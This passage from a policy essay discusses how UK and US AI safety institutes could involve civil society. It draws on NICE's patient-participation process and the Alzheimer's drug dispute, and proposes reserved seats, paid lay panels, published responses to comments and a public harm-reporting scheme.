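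The arrangement resembles partnership on Arnstein's ladder, though the unions' partner is the university. The research should produce guidance for people who monitor AI at work, which could help a warehouse worker even if the institute never changes a test. But the arrangement gives unions no say over what the institute examines in an unreleased model. Most British workers don't belong to a union, so somebody would have to reach them another way.

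Later grants have suited community groups less well. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 for research within the UK AI Security Institute's remit. The institute normally pays only when the work is finished and it has approved the final report, although it may agree to instalments. A small charity usually cannot cover a researcher's salary for a year while it waits, as a university can.

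Another programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, three times as many as the systemic grants did, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This research could benefit everyone who uses AI, but it offers few openings for someone who knows how a benefits office or a delivery company treats people.

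### How NICE hears from patients

NICE has a statutory basis. When it recommends a new drug, the health service in England must normally, by law, make it available within three months. This gives patients good reason to take part and companies good reason to cooperate.

Suppose a company has developed a drug for a blood disease that leaves people exhausted. A charity for people with the disease can act at five points:

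1. NICE drafts a scope, which sets out who might receive the drug, what the committee will compare it with and which results will count. If the draft lists survival but not fatigue, the charity can ask NICE to add fatigue.
2. The charity sends written evidence about life with the disease, and nominates patients or carers to speak as experts.
3. A committee of doctors, statisticians, health economists, lay members and others discusses the evidence. The patient experts answer questions but do not decide. The lay members share in the decision.
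4. If the committee's draft recommendation rejects or restricts the drug, NICE opens a consultation, then publishes the comments and its responses.
5. The charity can appeal against the final draft on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or reached a conclusion that was unreasonable given the evidence. A separate panel hears the appeal and can send the decision back.

The first step may matter most. A patient who describes her fatigue at the third step will have little effect if the committee's calculations can't account for it. If the scope includes fatigue, the company has to produce data on it and the economists have to put a value on any improvement.

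It is hard to establish how often patients' evidence changes a recommendation, because a committee weighs it together with clinical trials and cost estimates. A patient's account can show whether an improvement measured in a trial makes a difference at home, but it cannot establish that the drug caused the improvement or reduce the drug's cost.

#### The dispute over dementia drugs

The effects of a legal challenge are easier to trace. In 2006 NICE restricted three Alzheimer's drugs to people at a moderate stage of the disease, which doctors were to identify largely by scores on a standard test of memory and thinking. Eisai, which sold one of the drugs, challenged the decision in court with the support of the Alzheimer's Society.

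In 2007 the High Court ruled that NICE had not properly considered people whose scores the test could distort, such as those with learning disabilities or limited English, and NICE had to amend its guidance. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that it was also unfair for NICE to let the parties read the spreadsheet behind its cost estimates but not run it with different assumptions. The restriction stayed in place until 2011, when NICE reviewed newer evidence and recommended the drugs for mild disease as well.

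The first ruling concerned a measurement that worked less well for some people than for others, a problem that institutes also face. The Network, for example, found that its automated graders disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. A court could order NICE to make a correction, but speakers of those languages had nobody to appeal to.

But the case also shows the limits of a right to challenge. A drug company brought it, and a charity acting alone might not have risked the legal costs. People who get unfair results from a model will seldom find a rich company with the same interests.

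#### What would transfer

| Step at NICE | Possible equivalent at an institute | How well it would transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the scope | Comments on which harms, languages and groups the tests should cover | Well, since the list need not reveal any test questions |
| Patient experts | People who have used an AI system, or whom one has judged, describe how it fails | Well for familiar uses, badly for new abilities |
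| Lay committee members | Lay members help to set yearly priorities | Well, if the secret tests stay with cleared staff |
| Published responses | Replies to comments on draft guidance and on the list of harms | Well |
| Appeal | Review of a refusal to test for a harm | Partly, because an institute's results bind nobody |

NICE's task is easier in one respect, because it knows what a drug is for and who will take it. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out when it compared models with medicines. A NICE appraisal also takes months, while an AI safety institute may have only a short time with a model before its release. Evidence from outsiders would therefore be more useful when an institute plans its work for the year than when it tests a particular model.

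Companies offer NICE confidential discounts, so its committees hold part of a meeting in public and part in private. An AI safety institute could divide its meetings in the same way, but it would need to be stricter, because a leaked method for making a pathogen could kill people.

### Proposals for institutes

#### Reserved seats

Gálvez Callirgos proposes that international organisations reserve advisory or voting seats for civil society and fill them through open calls in several languages. AI safety institutes could do the same. The British government has already accepted a version of this idea for its AI and Future of Work Unit, which studies AI's effects on jobs. Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, reports that the unit has an advisory panel of experts from business and trade unions, including Mike Clancy, the general secretary of the union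 Prospect. The ministry that announced the unit in January then also housed the AI Security Institute.

Critics can fairly object that well-organised groups would capture the seats. A national charity with a policy department is more likely to win one than six people who lost their benefits to the same software error. These groups may also have interests of their own. Many patient charities accept money from drug companies, and a digital rights group might depend on a foundation with strong views about AI.

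Open selection, short terms and public disclosure of each member's funding would reduce this risk but not remove it. Institutes already hear from organised interests. Industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, more than any other group, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Leaving the seats empty would preserve that imbalance.

Secrecy is a more awkward problem. Members cannot report back on confidential results, but if they see nothing, they cannot tell whether the institute took their advice. The best compromise is probably to let them vote on subjects, languages and publication, where little needs to be secret, and leave the dangerous details to staff.

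#### Paid community panels

An institute could recruit people with direct experience of AI systems, such as couriers, benefit claimants and patients, instead of choosing organisations, and pay them for their time. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a related proposal to the United Nations, calls for public participation to be part of the structure of AI governance. Connected by Data convened a panel of members of the public during the 2023 summit, but no government had to respond to its recommendations, which shows why a place in that structure matters.

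A panel would be stronger if the institute promised in advance to run at least one test that its members chose. In disputes over data centres, a developer can make a similar commitment by signing an enforceable agreement with local residents. The Institute for Human Rights and Business recommends such agreements in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), but warns that they depend on how much bargaining power a community has. A panel would have less power than residents, who can delay construction, because its members could do little except resign in public if the safety institute broke its promise.

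Panels also cost money. The OECD essay draws on work in Malawi on a crisis reporting system overseen by community councils, where travel, translation and payments to participants exceed a typical AI development budget. A British panel need not be so expensive. Thirty people meeting for four days a year at £150 a day each would receive £18,000 in total. Even if travel, interpreters and staff raised the total to £150,000, the panel would cost less than the largest systemic safety grants. The expense would take a larger share of the American institute's budget, which is around $10 million a year for all its work.

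Singapore's testing suggests that lay people can contribute to technical work, though some officials will doubt it. Testers there needed only a single message to draw out most of the biased answers they found, which takes knowledge of a culture more than skill with software. Responsible AI UK is funding a project led by the University of Glasgow to build tools that let people without a background in AI take part in audits. If the tools work, a panel could examine results as well as suggest what to test.

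Deciding who belongs on the panel is harder. According to the OECD essay, age, gender and ethnicity affect who takes part in a community and whose voice carries weight. Majority votes can make this worse, as in Singapore, where disability never reached any country's top three. An institute could avoid the problem by letting groups take turns choosing a test, but it would still have to decide which groups go first.

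#### A duty to answer comments

Gálvez Callirgos wants international organisations to publish reports that show how they responded to each consultation. NICE already does this for its draft recommendations. Publishing such reports would cost an institute little compared with running a panel, and would make it much easier to tell whose comments had led to a change.

Answering every submission would also take time. The American institute received about 400 submissions on the security of AI agents, and guidance on a fast-moving subject can be out of date before staff have answered them all. Grouping the comments by theme would keep the work manageable, because one reply would be enough for everyone who asked for the same change, as long as each of them could find it.

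Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that when an institution has to document participation, it favours comments that fit its categories. A suggestion to reword a paragraph is easy to log and answer, but a demand not to use a system at all fits none of them, so the institution may record that it "consulted" the objector and then carry on. A legal duty would not prevent this, because officials would still decide what counts as an answer.

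Pandey and Saxena base this argument on 22 documents about three American cases:

- In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to assess the risk that a child is being neglected or abused, decisions made during procurement and design had closed off the main questions before any public engagement began.
- In Detroit, a fully documented process on police surveillance, including facial recognition, changed nothing.
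- In Oakland, an ordinance gave residents more power over the police's surveillance technology, but it contained an exception for urgent circumstances, which the campaigners behind it immediately recognised as a loophole.

The cases were chosen to illustrate different forms of the problem, so they do not show how common it is. The agencies involved also had direct power over residents, which an AI safety institute lacks. Still, the argument fits the second draft of NIST's misuse guidance, which dropped the mention of bias from its section on scope after critics objected to bias being excluded.

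An institute could reduce the problem by answering objections to its scope separately and naming the official who made each decision. Critics could then take those specific answers to a parliamentary committee or a court. Pandey and Saxena would probably want more. They point out that early participatory design in Scandinavia worked because trade unions had power of their own and could hold employers to an agreement. A written reply would strengthen a group's argument without giving the group that kind of power.

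#### Public harm reporting

In 2023 the British government suggested a process for reporting harms, and a year later civil society groups asked the American institute for one. A simple version would let anyone describe how an AI system had harmed them. The institute would acknowledge each report, look for patterns and regularly publish a summary of the tests it had added as a result.

An institute with a small staff might be overwhelmed by complaints about minor chatbot errors, such as a wrong recipe, or by identical messages from a campaign. Britain's Yellow Card scheme for medicines offers a partial solution. Patients as well as doctors can use it to report suspected side effects. One report does not prove that a drug caused a rash, but a cluster of them helps the regulator decide what to investigate. Similarly, forty reports that a chatbot confuses two kinds of insulin would justify a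 test, even if some were mistaken. The British institute has already funded some of the groundwork through a systemic safety grant to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham for a study of how to investigate and learn from AI incidents.

Some reports, such as a description of how to get around a model's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish. Staff could withhold the details until the developer had fixed the flaw, as security researchers commonly do with software. Staff would also have to tell people plainly that an institute cannot award compensation, and pass individual complaints to a regulator that might be able to help.

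Many people don't know that an AI system has affected them, and this is the hardest gap to close. Somebody who argues with a chatbot can report what it wrote, but a job applicant rejected by software may receive only a rejection email. An institute that relied on individual reports would learn a lot about chatbots and very little about hiring. It would need reports from people who see many cases, such as union representatives and welfare advisers, who might notice that an employer keeps rejecting the same kind of applicant.
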